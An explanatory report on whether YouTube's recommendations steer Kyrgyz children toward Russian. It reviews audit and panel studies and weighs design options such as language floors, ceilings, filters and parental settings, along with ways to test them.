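If the standard deviation of weekly viewing time is 1.5 times the mean, detecting a 1% loss takes 360,000 users per group, and detecting a 0.3% loss takes 4 million. Adjusting for how much each person watched before the test can reduce these numbers. Taobao's engineers made this kind of adjustment with a method called CUPED. If viewing before and during the test has a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of users needed.

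Four full weeks would be a reasonable minimum for the test, since people behave differently at weekends and may react to the novelty at first. After that, the service could keep a small group on the old lists for six months to look for slower effects on satisfaction and on how many people leave. The service should treat both groups the same way in other experiments during that time, or the comparison will pick up unrelated changes.

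The service should break down results by the language people usually watch, how often they visit, whether they are new, and whether the account belongs to a child. Smaller groups have wider margins of error, about three times as wide for a subgroup with a tenth of the users, so the service should either recruit more of these users or accept that it can detect only larger losses.

Splitting users into test groups does not fully isolate the creators, because a channel that gains viewers in one group may post more videos, which users in every group can then see. Giving each group its own creators prevents this but leaves every user with a smaller catalogue, which caused the losses in *The Price of Isolation*. It is simpler to split only the users and accept that the test can't measure how creators respond.

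The service also needs to fix the stopping rule in advance. It might accept a loss of up to 1% of viewing time. After four weeks, it would adopt the highest target for which the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in viewing time is above −1%, provided no important subgroup shows a clear loss of more than 3%. A non-significant result would not be enough, because a small test can easily produce one.

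Checking for harm every week is sensible, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, four weekly checks would flag a harmless change about 13% of the time. A 1.25% threshold at each check keeps the total risk at or below 5%. If a group's loss is significant at that threshold and larger than the agreed limit, the service should return those users to the old lists and try a lower target.

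## Evidence that recommendations favour a dominant language

A target for local-language videos makes sense only if recommendations currently give them less exposure than they should. The most detailed evidence about a single language comes from Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where Russian is still an official language. Parents in Bishkek, the capital, told researchers that YouTube was leading their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz, and Escher and colleagues designed an audit to test this claim.

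### What children in Bishkek watched

The fieldwork behind the audit took about eight months. The researchers spent time with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families, who had a total of 46 children, and recorded more than 100 hours of everyday life. They saw the children watch 74 YouTube videos, of which 70 were in Russian, one was in English and three had only instrumental music. Parents said their children spent at least two or three hours a day online, and the children often repeated phrases from their favourite Russian-language videos.

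Parents had tried to change this. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, and the children then watched almost entirely in English. According to WIRED's *This Indigenous Language Survived Russian Occupation. Can It Survive YouTube?*, one mother paid the internet bill a day late every month to give the family a day offline.

The 70 Russian videos reflect the children's choices as well as YouTube's recommendations, because children often searched for what they wanted. The families also may not be typical, because the researchers found them through personal contacts. To separate YouTube's recommendations from the children's choices, the researchers needed viewers whose behaviour they could control.

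### Three experiments with simulated viewers

They used a sock-puppet audit, in which programs imitate users and record what a platform shows them. Each program ran once, on a computer in Kyrgyzstan, in a fresh browser with Kyrgyz set as its preferred language. There were three experiments:

1. **Homepage.** The researchers ran 232 programs in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Each opened YouTube as a new user and recorded the first six videos.
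2. **Search.** Programs entered 144 popular queries, 59 on children's interests and 85 on adults', and recorded the top ten results. They tried each query as people had originally typed it, in Russian and in Kyrgyz.
3. **Browsing.** Each program watched ten videos for about five minutes each. These were for either children or adults, and in either Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight steps, opening a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time, and recorded six recommendations per step.

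Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos by hand, because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Two students labelled each video, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a language are its share divided by everything else, and an odds ratio compares two of these:

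odds = share ÷ (1 − share)

odds ratio = odds in one case ÷ odds in the other

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 15% of results were in Kyrgyz, a ratio of 4.81 in favour of Russian would mean that 46% were in Russian.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Russian against Kyrgyz, new users in Bishkek | 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.15 |
| Russian against Kyrgyz, new users in Kochkor | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.32 |
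| Russian results, children's queries against adults' | 1.51 | 1.37 to 1.68 |
| Kyrgyz results, children's queries against adults' | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Russian against Kyrgyz, queries spelled alike in both languages | 4.81 | 3.53 to 6.56 |
| English against Kyrgyz, after Kyrgyz children's videos and eight steps | 1.75 | 1.14 to 2.69 |

### The homepage

New users in Bishkek saw Russian and Kyrgyz videos about equally often. Those in Kochkor saw slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones, but neither this gap nor the difference between the two places was statistically significant.

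Whether an equal split is biased depends on the share it is compared with. In the 2009 census, 23% of people in Bishkek said Russian was their native language, so an equal split between the two languages gives Russian about twice that share of exposure. In the region around Kochkor the figure was 0.06%, so by that standard the homepage there was heavily tilted towards Russian. But YouTube may not have known that the programs were in Kochkor, since an internet address often identifies little more than the country.

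### Search

Most of the children's queries were originally in Russian, and they returned mostly Russian videos. Queries in Kyrgyz returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language, which is the clearest evidence that YouTube does not hide Kyrgyz content from people who search for it.

But that result combines adults' and children's queries, and children's queries did much worse. An odds ratio of 0.12 would reduce a 30% share of Kyrgyz results to 5%. Escher and colleagues suggest that parents translate a child's request into Kyrgyz before searching. This should help, but perhaps less than the combined result implies.

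Differences in the queries explain part of the gap between children and adults. The adults' list includes "Kyrgyz film", "songs in Kyrgyz" and "karaoke in Kyrgyz", which still specify Kyrgyz content when translated into Russian. The children's list includes "Russian fairy tales", Baba Yaga and several searches for *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon. Translating these searches into Kyrgyz doesn't change where most of the matching videos come from.

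YouTube favoured Russian most strongly for queries spelled the same in both languages. For "Harry Potter" or "Minecraft", it had to infer which language the user wanted, and it apparently did not use the browser's Kyrgyz setting. But some of these queries were for Russian-language material, such as the blogger Vlad A4 and the wartime song "Katyusha". Another, "films 2022", uses a Russian plural, and the same list includes a different Kyrgyz word for "films". A fairer test would use only names equally popular in both languages.

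### Browsing

Programs that watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps, and programs that watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian ones. Recommendations shifted away from the starting language only for programs that watched Kyrgyz children's videos. Kyrgyz videos were the most common at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered them.

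This result, the audit's most striking, is not evidence of a drift towards Russian. The labels also make the English lead less certain, because a video counted as English if any English appeared in it. The students disagreed over a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon with an English title card but no speech.

The lead may also be less certain than the published statistics suggest. The models treat the six recommendations on a page as independent, although videos on the same page tend to be alike. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the confidence interval for English against Kyrgyz would widen to roughly 0.95 to 3.2, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The gap between the Kyrgyz adult and child programs is much larger and should remain after correcting for this correlation.

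Escher and colleagues also conclude that programs with a history of Kyrgyz children's videos got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did, but these results come from two different experiments. New users saw only a homepage, while the browsing programs also recorded suggestions from video pages, after several steps had added to their history.

Those steps matter because the programs chose at random. Suppose half the recommendations are in Kyrgyz. A child who wants Kyrgyz can pick it every time, but a program choosing at random opens something else half the time, and YouTube then counts that video as a sign of interest. Random choice can't fully explain the result, because it didn't lead the other programs away from their starting language. But it does make the test a better model of a viewer who accepts whatever is recommended than of a child or parent who keeps choosing Kyrgyz.

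YouTube recommended more Kyrgyz videos when another version of the test simulated an adult and a child sharing a device. A program played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, paused for five minutes, then played ten for children. Kyrgyz recommendations outnumbered those in Russian and those in English at every step. Even when the ten children's videos were in Russian, the adult's history raised the number of Kyrgyz recommendations. Many of the videos that YouTube recommended most often on shared devices were Kyrgyz films. The researchers think these would appeal to children as well as adults, but no children took part in this test.

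### A misread statistic

The students also labelled the apparent ethnicity of people in the videos. Ethnic Kyrgyz people appeared in 2.7% of the 4,424 Russian-language videos, so few of these videos seem to come from Kyrgyz creators. Across all 10,741 videos in the study, the share was 12.8% (1,378 videos), not 2.7% as WIRED reported. The overall share is also hard to interpret because cartoons often show no people.

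### Is there too little to recommend?

Escher and colleagues say there are plenty of Kyrgyz videos; a shortage could otherwise explain much of this pattern. Two channels that parents often mentioned, one backed by the state and one run by UNICEF, have posted more than 1,300 hours of children's videos, enough for an hour a day for over three and a half years. These two channels supplied only a fifth of the Kyrgyz children's videos that the audit collected. D Billions, a children's studio in Bishkek with one of the most-viewed channels in the world, has more than 600 videos on its Kyrgyz channel.

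This shows that YouTube could fill a child's day with Kyrgyz videos, but not that it has enough good matches for each interest. A child who likes Minecraft may have thousands of Russian videos to choose from and only a handful in Kyrgyz, and 1,300 hours from two channels wouldn't change that.

The researchers also argue that if supply determined recommendations, English would dominate, because it is the most common language on YouTube. This argument rules out only the simplest supply explanation. A recommender learns from what similar people watch, and people in Kyrgyzstan are much more likely to watch Russian videos than users elsewhere. Supply and local viewing habits together could favour Russian without any rule about language.

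The Kyrgyz government has been trying to increase the supply of children's content in Kyrgyz. In August 2026 the state news agency, Kabar, reported on new initiatives to develop it (*Мамлекеттик тилди өнүктүрүүдө жаңы кадам*, 2026). These initiatives would help most if such content is actually scarce.

McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew random samples of YouTube videos and used language-detection software to compare English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. Researchers could use the same method to estimate the share of videos in Kyrgyz, but they would probably need a very large sample. If one video in 10,000 were in Kyrgyz, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. Counting the suitable Kyrgyz and Russian videos for each of the audit's 59 children's queries would take less work and be more useful.

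### The unknown mechanism

Escher and colleagues could not inspect YouTube's system, and they say supply and popularity are both possible causes. YouTube did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment. The researchers argue that a technical explanation wouldn't justify the outcome, and they want YouTube to change it, for example by adding language filters.

The cause still determines which remedy would work. Re-ranking could promote Kyrgyz videos that reach the candidate pool with low scores, but not videos that never reach it. People outside YouTube could narrow down the cause using the Soviet-era cartoons with Kyrgyz voice-overs that the researchers found. If YouTube recommended the Russian version of a cartoon far more often than the Kyrgyz one to programs that had played only Kyrgyz videos, differences in subject or quality could not be the reason.

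The results also may not describe YouTube's current system. The search queries date from May 2023, and the paper came out in April 2026 without giving a date for the experiments. In the meantime, YouTube has been developing recommenders based on language models.

The simulated children also differed from real ones. They had no account and a history of only ten or twenty videos, and they used a desktop browser. Children in the fieldwork watched on phones and televisions, often in groups, and liked to rewatch videos. A real child's history could lead to recommendations that favour Russian more strongly than the audit found, or that keep repeating a few favourite Kyrgyz videos.

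The researchers also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria they expected YouTube to favour French, the former colonial language, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. They concluded that they couldn't interpret this result without knowing more about local concerns. The result also counts against any general rule that YouTube favours the language of a former empire. Local viewing habits may matter more.

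### Real viewers in Ukraine and Poland

*The Piggyback Trick* (Kulchynsky, Pastukh and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, analysed the viewing of 205 Ukrainians who installed a tracking app in the summer of 2023. The more Russian-language videos people watched, the more YouTube recommended to them, and the relationship was almost linear. The same was true of Ukrainian-language videos.

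This resembles the Kyrgyz audit's results for adults, whose recommendations also followed their viewing. It suggests that YouTube responds to an individual's language rather than pushing everyone towards Russian. But YouTube could still favour Russian, because the line would also be straight if everyone's recommendations contained 10 percentage points more Russian than their viewing did. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people partly watch what YouTube recommends.

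The panel included nobody who avoided Russian completely, so it can't show whether such a person would stop getting Russian recommendations. This matters in Ukraine, where many people decided to give up Russian after the invasion of February 2022. A companion article, *How to Curb Disinformation in Your YouTube Feed*, argues that viewing history makes this harder, because YouTube keeps recommending what they used to watch. That is plausible, but the panel began more than a year after the invasion, and Kulchynsky and colleagues say it is unclear how quickly YouTube adapts.

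The project also tracked 122 people in Poland. They encountered fewer videos with pro-Russian messages than the Ukrainians did, which the companion article attributes to a language barrier, as most Poles don't speak Russian. If so, people are exposed to a dominant language partly because they understand it. However, the study mainly examined disinformation and did not measure whether Polish viewers got less Polish content than they wanted. Both panels consisted of adults who used YouTube on a computer, so they provide little evidence about children with phones.

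### Local music

Studies of music recommendation measure bias more precisely, though by country rather than language. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) calculate bias in the same way as disparate visibility, using the local share of each user's past listening as the reference. A negative value means the system recommends less local music than users already play.

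Matrosova and colleagues retested a 2022 study of users of Last.fm, a site popular with keen music fans. In that study, a neural network called NeuMF recommended too little local music, while in most countries the older method ItemKNN recommended more of it than people played. For the retest, they trained the same two models on data from 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer in France, Germany and Brazil. With the original settings, both models favoured local music in all three countries.

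The direction of the bias also depended on seemingly minor choices. In some cases it reversed when the researchers trained a model on one country's users instead of everyone's, or when they lengthened the list of recommendations. On the Deezer data, NeuMF was biased against German music when the researchers classified artists by where they mainly worked, but in favour of it when they classified artists by where they came from. Among tracks with a country label, French users' share of local music was 50% by the first definition and 34% by the second. In Brazil, about 60% of plays had no country label.

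The researchers used standard models they had trained themselves, not Deezer's own recommender. Their results still weaken any claim based on a single dataset labelled in one way. The Kyrgyz audit's hand labels are much more complete, but the audit covers only one platform and one set of queries.

A small bias could also grow as people's choices become training data. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated this with nearly 12,000 Last.fm users. In each of 100 rounds, a model recommended ten tracks to every user, the simulation added one of them to the user's history, and the model trained again on the result. At the start, local music made up 18% of what people played. The table shows how far its share had changed by the end, relative to that starting point:

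| Model | Local share of recommendations | Local share of listening histories |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks only | −47.5% | −22.5% |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | −19.5% |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | −10.5% |
| BPR | −6.6% | −7.0% |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | −3.6% |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +2.1% |

Local music made up 18% of listening but only about 11% of NeuMF's recommendations. The changes for LightGCN and for ItemKNN's local share were not statistically significant, so decline is not inevitable. But although ItemKNN's average was stable, the mix of countries in its recommendations differed greatly from individual users' histories, more than with any other model except the one that recommended only popular tracks.

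American music took only some of the places that local music lost. Lesota and colleagues think tracks from many other countries gradually replaced local ones, because local music had a small share to begin with. Similarly, English and wordless videos, rather than Russian ones, overtook Kyrgyz videos in the Kyrgyz browsing test. A rule that limited only one dominant language could therefore leave the local language no better off.

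Like the programs in Kyrgyzstan, the simulated listeners were not selective. They accepted one track from every list and were only about two and a half times as likely to choose the first track as the tenth. Real listeners can search for local music or ignore the recommendations, which would slow the decline.

### From watching to speaking

None of these studies measured whether recommendations changed which language people speak. Escher and colleagues offer suggestive evidence, including phrases that children copied from videos and reports of children learning Russian in villages where few people speak it. A government employee described a granddaughter in a village who could name colours in English and Russian but not in Kyrgyz. Such cases are hard to explain without some kind of media, but they are anecdotes, and the audit did not follow children over time.

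Children in Bishkek have many other reasons to speak Russian. Some middle-class parents mostly speak it with them, and adults widely see it as necessary for a good career. Azattyk's *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады* reports that 40% of about 147,000 new first-graders entered Russian-language classes, and that demand for Russian-language schools remains strong in Bishkek and other large cities. A child who already speaks Russian at home and at school will probably look for Russian videos, so the language children speak affects what they watch, as well as the reverse.

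Separating the two would take an experiment with real families. Researchers could randomly choose some of the volunteer families, help them set up shared devices with a Kyrgyz viewing history, and test all the children's Kyrgyz and Russian before the change and a year later. They would also need to record what the children watched, because more Kyrgyz recommendations would have little effect on speech if children scrolled past them.

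## Limiting dominant-language recommendations for a chosen audience

Escher and colleagues propose several changes to YouTube. It could limit repeated recommendations of Russian-language videos to Kyrgyz children, treat an ambiguous search from Kyrgyzstan as a search for Kyrgyz videos, or let users filter recommendations by language. It could also borrow from fairness research, using geographic re-ranking like CONFIGRE's or commonality, which measures whether a whole population becomes familiar with a category. The researchers tested only things that families can do themselves, such as sharing a device, and did not build or test any of these changes to YouTube.

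The fairness methods would also need adapting. Researchers designed most of them to give providers a fair share of exposure across all of a platform's traffic. Kyrgyz parents care about what their own children are shown, which is a tiny part of that traffic, and they may not mind which channel supplies it.

### A target for one audience

A suitable target would set a minimum for this share, for every child in the audience:

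Kyrgyz share for one child = exposure of Kyrgyz videos in that child's lists this week ÷ exposure of all videos in that child's lists this week

Counting over a week lets one page fall short if later pages make up for it. But one child's surplus can't make up for another's shortage, so a platform that used running totals, as FairCo does, would have to keep a separate total for each child. How the places are divided among channels matters less than usual, because a child might be perfectly happy if one excellent Kyrgyz channel filled all the Kyrgyz places, even though that would fail an audit of provider fairness.

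The platform would have to report results for the audience separately, because a platform-wide average would barely show a loss in recommendation quality. If the audience is one user in 1,000, a 10% drop in the quality of its lists lowers that average by only 0.01%.

The target has to come from what parents say they want, not from viewing history, because that history is what they are complaining about. Gómez and colleagues set each group's target to its share of past ratings. Of the 74 videos that children watched in the Bishkek fieldwork, 70 were in Russian and none was in Kyrgyz. A target based on that history would give Russian 5.7 of the six places on a page and Kyrgyz none, and an audit using the same reference would find nothing wrong.

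### Why a ceiling on Russian isn't enough

To protect children, YouTube already limits repeated recommendations of some videos, such as those that promote problematic body ideals or show verbal aggression. Escher and colleagues suggest a similar limit on Russian-language videos. Almost anything else can replace the videos about body ideals, but parents who want their children to hear Kyrgyz care a great deal about what replaces the Russian ones.

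Suppose a page has six places. The candidate pool has four Russian videos with relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.77, four English ones from 0.70 to 0.67 and three Kyrgyz ones from 0.60 to 0.58, all in steps of 0.01. These are the highest-scoring pages under different rules:

| Rule | Russian | English | Kyrgyz | Total score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.53 | 0 |
| At most two Russian | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.33 | 4.4% |
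| At least two Kyrgyz | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.4% |
| At least three Kyrgyz | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.14 | 8.6% |
| At most two Russian and at least three Kyrgyz | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.06 | 10.4% |

A ceiling of two Russian videos frees two places on the page, and English videos fill both because they have the next-highest scores. The page loses 4.4% of its total score and gains no Kyrgyz videos. A floor could have put two Kyrgyz videos on the page for the same loss.

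Combining the ceiling with a floor of three Kyrgyz videos gives two Russian, one English and three Kyrgyz, and cuts the total by 10.4%. The floor alone cuts it by 8.6%, and the ceiling adds another 1.8 points by replacing a Russian video with an English one. A platform needs the ceiling only if showing less Russian is a goal in its own right. If parents just want more Kyrgyz, the floor alone reduces the total less and doesn't single out a language for restriction.

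Similarly, the Bishkek family blocked Russian bloggers and got English videos instead. The ranking may not have caused this, since the children could have searched for English videos, but limiting one language without setting a minimum for another would have the same result.

If the platform sorts the six chosen videos by score, the Kyrgyz ones rank 4 to 6 and get only 36% of the exposure under logarithmic weights, although they make up half of the list. Requiring one Kyrgyz video in the top two places, two in the top four and three in the top six raises their share to 43%.

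The table shows losses in predicted relevance, which is an imperfect guide here. The system learned its scores from a history with hardly any Kyrgyz videos, so it may underrate them. The scores also estimate what the child will watch, and a parent who asks for more Kyrgyz may know that the child would rather watch Minecraft in Russian. The loss still matters, because a child who dislikes the page can search for something else or open another app.

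### Who is in the audience

A platform can't look up which of its users are Kyrgyz children. Location is too broad a criterion, because a rule for the whole country would also cover the children in Russian-language classes. Azattyk's figures imply that about 59,000 children started school in such classes this year. Guessing ethnicity from names or faces would bring the errors of inferred labels, and even when the guess was correct, the platform wouldn't know what the family wants.

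It would be simpler to ask caregivers to choose a language mix, such as "at least half in Kyrgyz", for a child's profile. YouTube Kids, YouTube's app for children, would be an obvious place for this setting, but it did not support Kyrgyzstan when Escher and colleagues designed their audit. Many children in the fieldwork used a family phone or television, where a setting on the adult's account would change the adult's recommendations too. A visible switch between the child's feed and the adult's would avoid that.

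An opt-in setting would not reach families who never open the settings menu. By 2022 as much as 20% of the Kyrgyz population was working abroad, leaving many households without one or both parents. Young mothers often look after in-laws as well as children. Adults in the study hid phones and remote controls on top of refrigerators and wardrobes, and struggled to enforce time limits. They are unlikely to keep adjusting a complicated setting.

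Asking one question during device setup would reach more families. The question could appear in both Kyrgyz and Russian and offer either language, a mixture or no preference. Applying the target to everyone by default would reach the most children, but it is unclear who has the authority to do that.

The children in the study ranged in age from nine months to 16 years. A parent can reasonably limit a toddler's recommendations, but a teenager would probably resent the same limit and know how to get around it.

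### Which language a video is in

At the time of the audit, public models that handled Kyrgyz could classify only text, and they couldn't detect when a text mixed languages. Identifying a video's language from its title instead of listening to it was unreliable, because YouTube had automatically translated the titles of some popular English videos into Russian.

By 2026 YouTube was detecting spoken language for automatic dubbing, which adds a machine-translated audio track to a video. As of August, YouTube's *Use automatic dubbing* listed about 30 original languages, including Russian, Turkish and Swahili but not Kyrgyz. A video gets no dub if the tool can't detect its language or doesn't support it. YouTube's everyday use of language detection doesn't show that it works for Kyrgyz.

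Related languages are likely to cause classification mistakes. When the audit's programs searched for adults' interests, 84% of the results in "other" languages were in Kazakh or Uzbek, and Kazakh is close to Kyrgyz. Suppose a pool of 500 videos contains 20 in Kyrgyz. A classifier that finds 90% of these and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest would pick out 18 Kyrgyz videos and about ten others, so more than a third of the videos eligible for the Kyrgyz places would be in another language.

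Checking by hand is affordable for a catalogue this small. The audit paid students $0.09 for each video they labelled. At that rate, having two people each check the 5,000 Kyrgyz children's videos that YouTube recommends most would cost about $900 in total. Software could suggest new videos for them to check.

Dubbing creates a harder problem, because the same video can play in different languages for different people. YouTube's tool can dub English videos into 20 languages, including Russian, but it can't dub anything into Kyrgyz. According to YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*, YouTube chooses the default audio language based on a viewer's watch history. If a ceiling replaces a Russian cartoon with an English one, a child with a Russian watch history may hear the replacement dubbed into Russian. A re-ranker that counted original languages would record less Russian,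 even though the child heard just as much of it.

The platform should instead count the audio track that will play for that child, which would also credit Kyrgyz dubs properly. YouTube's *Add Multi-language features to your videos* says that creators can upload audio tracks they have recorded themselves. If YouTube accepts Kyrgyz tracks, a studio could add one to a popular cartoon without posting a separate video. The track would help only if it played by default or the child knew how to select it.

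Automatic dubbing could one day make Kyrgyz videos plentiful. In May, YouTube (2026) wrote that a team was working on new languages, though it did not name them. If Kyrgyz is one of them, a child could choose from thousands of Minecraft videos in Kyrgyz. But YouTube warns that automatic dubs can contain errors and handle idioms and proper nouns badly. Children who copy phrases from videos could pick up the mistakes. A platform should count automatic dubs separately until Kyrgyz speakers have checked their quality.

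Videos without words need their own rule. If the platform counts them as "not Kyrgyz", a harmless music video takes a place that could have gone to a video in Russian or English. If the platform leaves them out of the calculation, a page with five wordless videos and one in Kyrgyz counts as 100% Kyrgyz. The platform could report Kyrgyz as a share of videos with speech and also require a minimum number of Kyrgyz videos.

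### Finding enough good videos

A floor of three requires at least three suitable Kyrgyz videos in every candidate pool. For children whose families choose the setting, YouTube could add a candidate source that retrieves only the Kyrgyz children's videos that best match the child's interests. A child who likes football would then get Kyrgyz football videos, if there are any, rather than the most popular Kyrgyz nursery rhymes.

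The government is paying for more material, though cartoons are expensive. Kabar reports that the state language programme for 2026 to 2028 has three times the budget of earlier ones, including 35 million som for cartoons. Melis Murataliev, who chairs the state language commission, expects this to pay for five or six full-length films. At 90 minutes each, they would total at most nine hours, which a child who watches two or three hours a day would finish within five days. Children do like to rewatch videos, so the films would stay useful for longer than that. The programme also includes translating foreign cartoons, which would probably add more hours for the same money.

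New videos can help YouTube's recommendations only if someone uploads them to YouTube. Some of the new Kyrgyz children's material is on Nurkids, a separate platform that launched in August 2026.

Guaranteed places could also attract poor videos. A channel that knows YouTube must show three Kyrgyz videos on every page has a reason to produce cheap ones in bulk. A minimum relevance score would keep out some of these, but it measures whether children will watch a video, and they watch many poor ones.

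YouTube's categories offer little protection against misinformation. Kulchynsky and colleagues' study of Ukrainian viewers found videos about treating cancer with baking soda under "Education". A panel of Kyrgyz parents and teachers could approve channels instead, much like the editors that Ferraro and colleagues propose. Limiting each channel to one guaranteed place per page would stop a prolific producer from taking every place.

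### Home page, search and autoplay

Floors suit the home page best, because the child sees several videos at once and can choose among them. Re-ranking should change search results less, because a child who types a query in Russian has asked for something specific, and replacing the results would make search useless.

Of the audit's 144 queries, 52 were ambiguous because they had the same spelling in Kyrgyz and Russian. Escher and colleagues suggest using location to favour Kyrgyz for these, but a Russian-speaking child in Bishkek who types "Harry Potter" would then get results in the wrong language. The family's language setting is a better guide. YouTube could put Kyrgyz results first for families who asked for them, without changing anyone else's results.

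Spelling can also make a query's language hard to identify. People in Kyrgyzstan often type Russian letters in place of special Kyrgyz ones because the Russian letters are easier to reach on standard keyboards. A query that looks Russian may therefore be informal Kyrgyz. The search engine could also try the likely Kyrgyz spelling, at least for families with the setting on.

If autoplay always picks the top-scoring video, the child in the example will watch only Russian-language videos, even though half the videos on the page are in Kyrgyz. To prevent this, the platform would have to play a Kyrgyz video whenever the Kyrgyz share of videos played falls below the target.

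A milder rule would keep autoplay in Kyrgyz after a child chooses a Kyrgyz video. This targets the drift away from Kyrgyz that the audit found after programs watched Kyrgyz children's videos. The odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation fell by two-thirds between the first and eighth browsing steps, which would reduce a 40% share of recommendations to 18%. The rule needs no quota and only extends choices the child has already made, but it does nothing for a child who never chooses a Kyrgyz video.

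Any of these changes should start small. In the six-place example, a floor of one Kyrgyz video lowers the total score by 2.0%, a floor of two by 4.4% and a floor of three by 8.6%. The third video lowers the score most because it displaces a Russian video, while the first two displace English ones. The platform could begin with one and add another after a few weeks if the child regularly watches the first. As the child watches more Kyrgyz videos, the scores of such videos should rise and the floor should lower the total less.

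If the child ignores the promoted Kyrgyz videos, the recommender may treat this as a dislike of Kyrgyz and lower the scores of all Kyrgyz videos, including good ones. Engineers could give less weight to ignored videos while the system is still learning what the child likes, and try Kyrgyz videos on other subjects before concluding that the child dislikes the language.

Recommendations may also reflect a viewer's old habits for some time. One Ukrainian in the study by Kulchynsky and colleagues, who often watched political videos, opened an English lesson. Only four of the 17 recommendations were relevant to the lesson, and others were political. This is a single case, but watching a few Kyrgyz cartoons may similarly do little to change recommendations after years of watching Russian ones.

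### What families can already do

YouTube's existing controls don't solve the problem. Users can choose preferred languages, but according to YouTube's *Watch videos in your preferred language*, the setting affects audio, titles and descriptions, not search results or recommendations. It might stop an English cartoon from playing in Russian, although Corbett (2026) writes in *Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* that it only partly avoids automatic dubs.

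YouTube's custom feeds come closer to letting a parent choose the language of a child's recommendations. Users describe the feed they want in words, so a parent could ask for cartoons in Kyrgyz for a six-year-old. In August 2026 YouTube offered this only in English in the United States, as an experiment. Each user could have one custom feed, which expired after 30 days without use. Videos watched there join the ordinary watch history, so a Kyrgyz feed might also improve the main home page. YouTube announced custom feeds at an event in September (Li, 2026, *YouTube announces Custom Feeds, GIF comments, and ’Your podcast lineup’*), so they may since have become more widely available. A Kyrgyz feed would still need enough Kyrgyz videos to choose from, and YouTube would have to identify the language correctly.

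The language filter that Escher and colleagues want would be easier to understand than a floor and would leave the choice with the family. It should let people choose which languages to show rather than which to hide. A filter that hides Russian works like a ceiling of zero, and in the six-place example it would fill the page with four English videos and two Kyrgyz ones. A filter that shows only Kyrgyz would leave three of the six places empty unless retrieval found more Kyrgyz videos. Some families may still prefer a strict filter, while others may want a mixture, which a floor can provide.

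Playlists avoid recommendations. One parent or teacher can make a list of good Kyrgyz videos and share it with hundreds of families, without software to detect languages. A list can cover a toddler's favourites but not every new interest of a ten-year-old, and someone has to keep it up to date. Escher and colleagues recommend playlists but did not test whether children stick to them.

They did test shared devices, and when the simulated adult and child both watched in Kyrgyz, the fall in Kyrgyz recommendations over eight steps was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the decline stops, because there were only 29 trials and the p-value was 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The simulated adult and child also watched the same number of videos. A real child who watches for three hours a day could easily influence the recommendations more than an adult who watches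 for 20 minutes, and an adult who watches in Russian wouldn't help keep Kyrgyz videos in the recommendations.

Sharing has other disadvantages. A parent who needs the phone has to take it away, and recommendations based on an adult's history may not suit a child. However, sharing costs nothing and families can start today, which is not true of any change that depends on YouTube.

A separate app offers the firmest control over language. Kabar's *Beeline NURKIDS* (2026), a notice marked as advertising, describes a catalogue of Kyrgyz children's films, cartoons and educational stories from the mobile operator Beeline. After three free days, access costs 3.5 som a day (about four US cents) for up to five devices at once, and watching doesn't use the customer's Beeline mobile data. The notice doesn't give the size of the catalogue. An app like this could suit young children whose parents choose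 what to open, but older children can go back to YouTube.

These are the main differences:

| Option | Needs YouTube to act | Tested in the audit | Works when no adult is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language filter | Yes | No | Yes, if the child can't switch it off |
| Shared playlist | No | No | Until the child leaves the playlist |
| Shared device | No | Yes, with simulated users | Yes, if an adult regularly watches in Kyrgyz on it |
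| Translating a child's searches | No | Yes, with simulated users | No |
| Kyrgyz-only app | No | No | Until the child opens YouTube |

Families could combine several of these. For example, a parent might play a Kyrgyz playlist on the family television every evening, which would work immediately and also build up a Kyrgyz history on the device.

### Measuring success and harm

YouTube could run the first test without any children. The audit's programs could play the same Kyrgyz or Russian videos with the new setting on and off, and record the languages of the videos recommended on the home page, in search results and by autoplay. This would reveal simple failures, such as English videos replacing Russian ones, before any families used the setting.

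In a trial with families, the platform should record how many Kyrgyz videos each child is offered and how many the child watches to the end. It should also count the children who were offered none, and use the audio track that played to determine which language children heard. Where a cartoon exists in both languages, the platform could give each version the better position equally often and record which one children choose.

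Commonality could serve as an additional check. Parents and teachers might choose 20 Kyrgyz programmes they want every child in the trial to come across. The score is zero if even one child is offered none of the 20, so it is a strict test of whether the system reaches everyone, but of little use for tracking gradual progress.

The platform should also ask parents and older children whether the recommendations are closer to what they wanted. Showing more Kyrgyz content is only a step towards what parents care about most, which is whether their children understand and speak the language.

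Some harms would show up in the platform's data. More searches in Russian, or a sharp fall in viewing time, would suggest that children are working around the setting. But a fall in viewing time is not necessarily a harm, because many of these parents want their children to watch less. The data wouldn't show whether a child has moved to TikTok, so researchers would have to ask the family.

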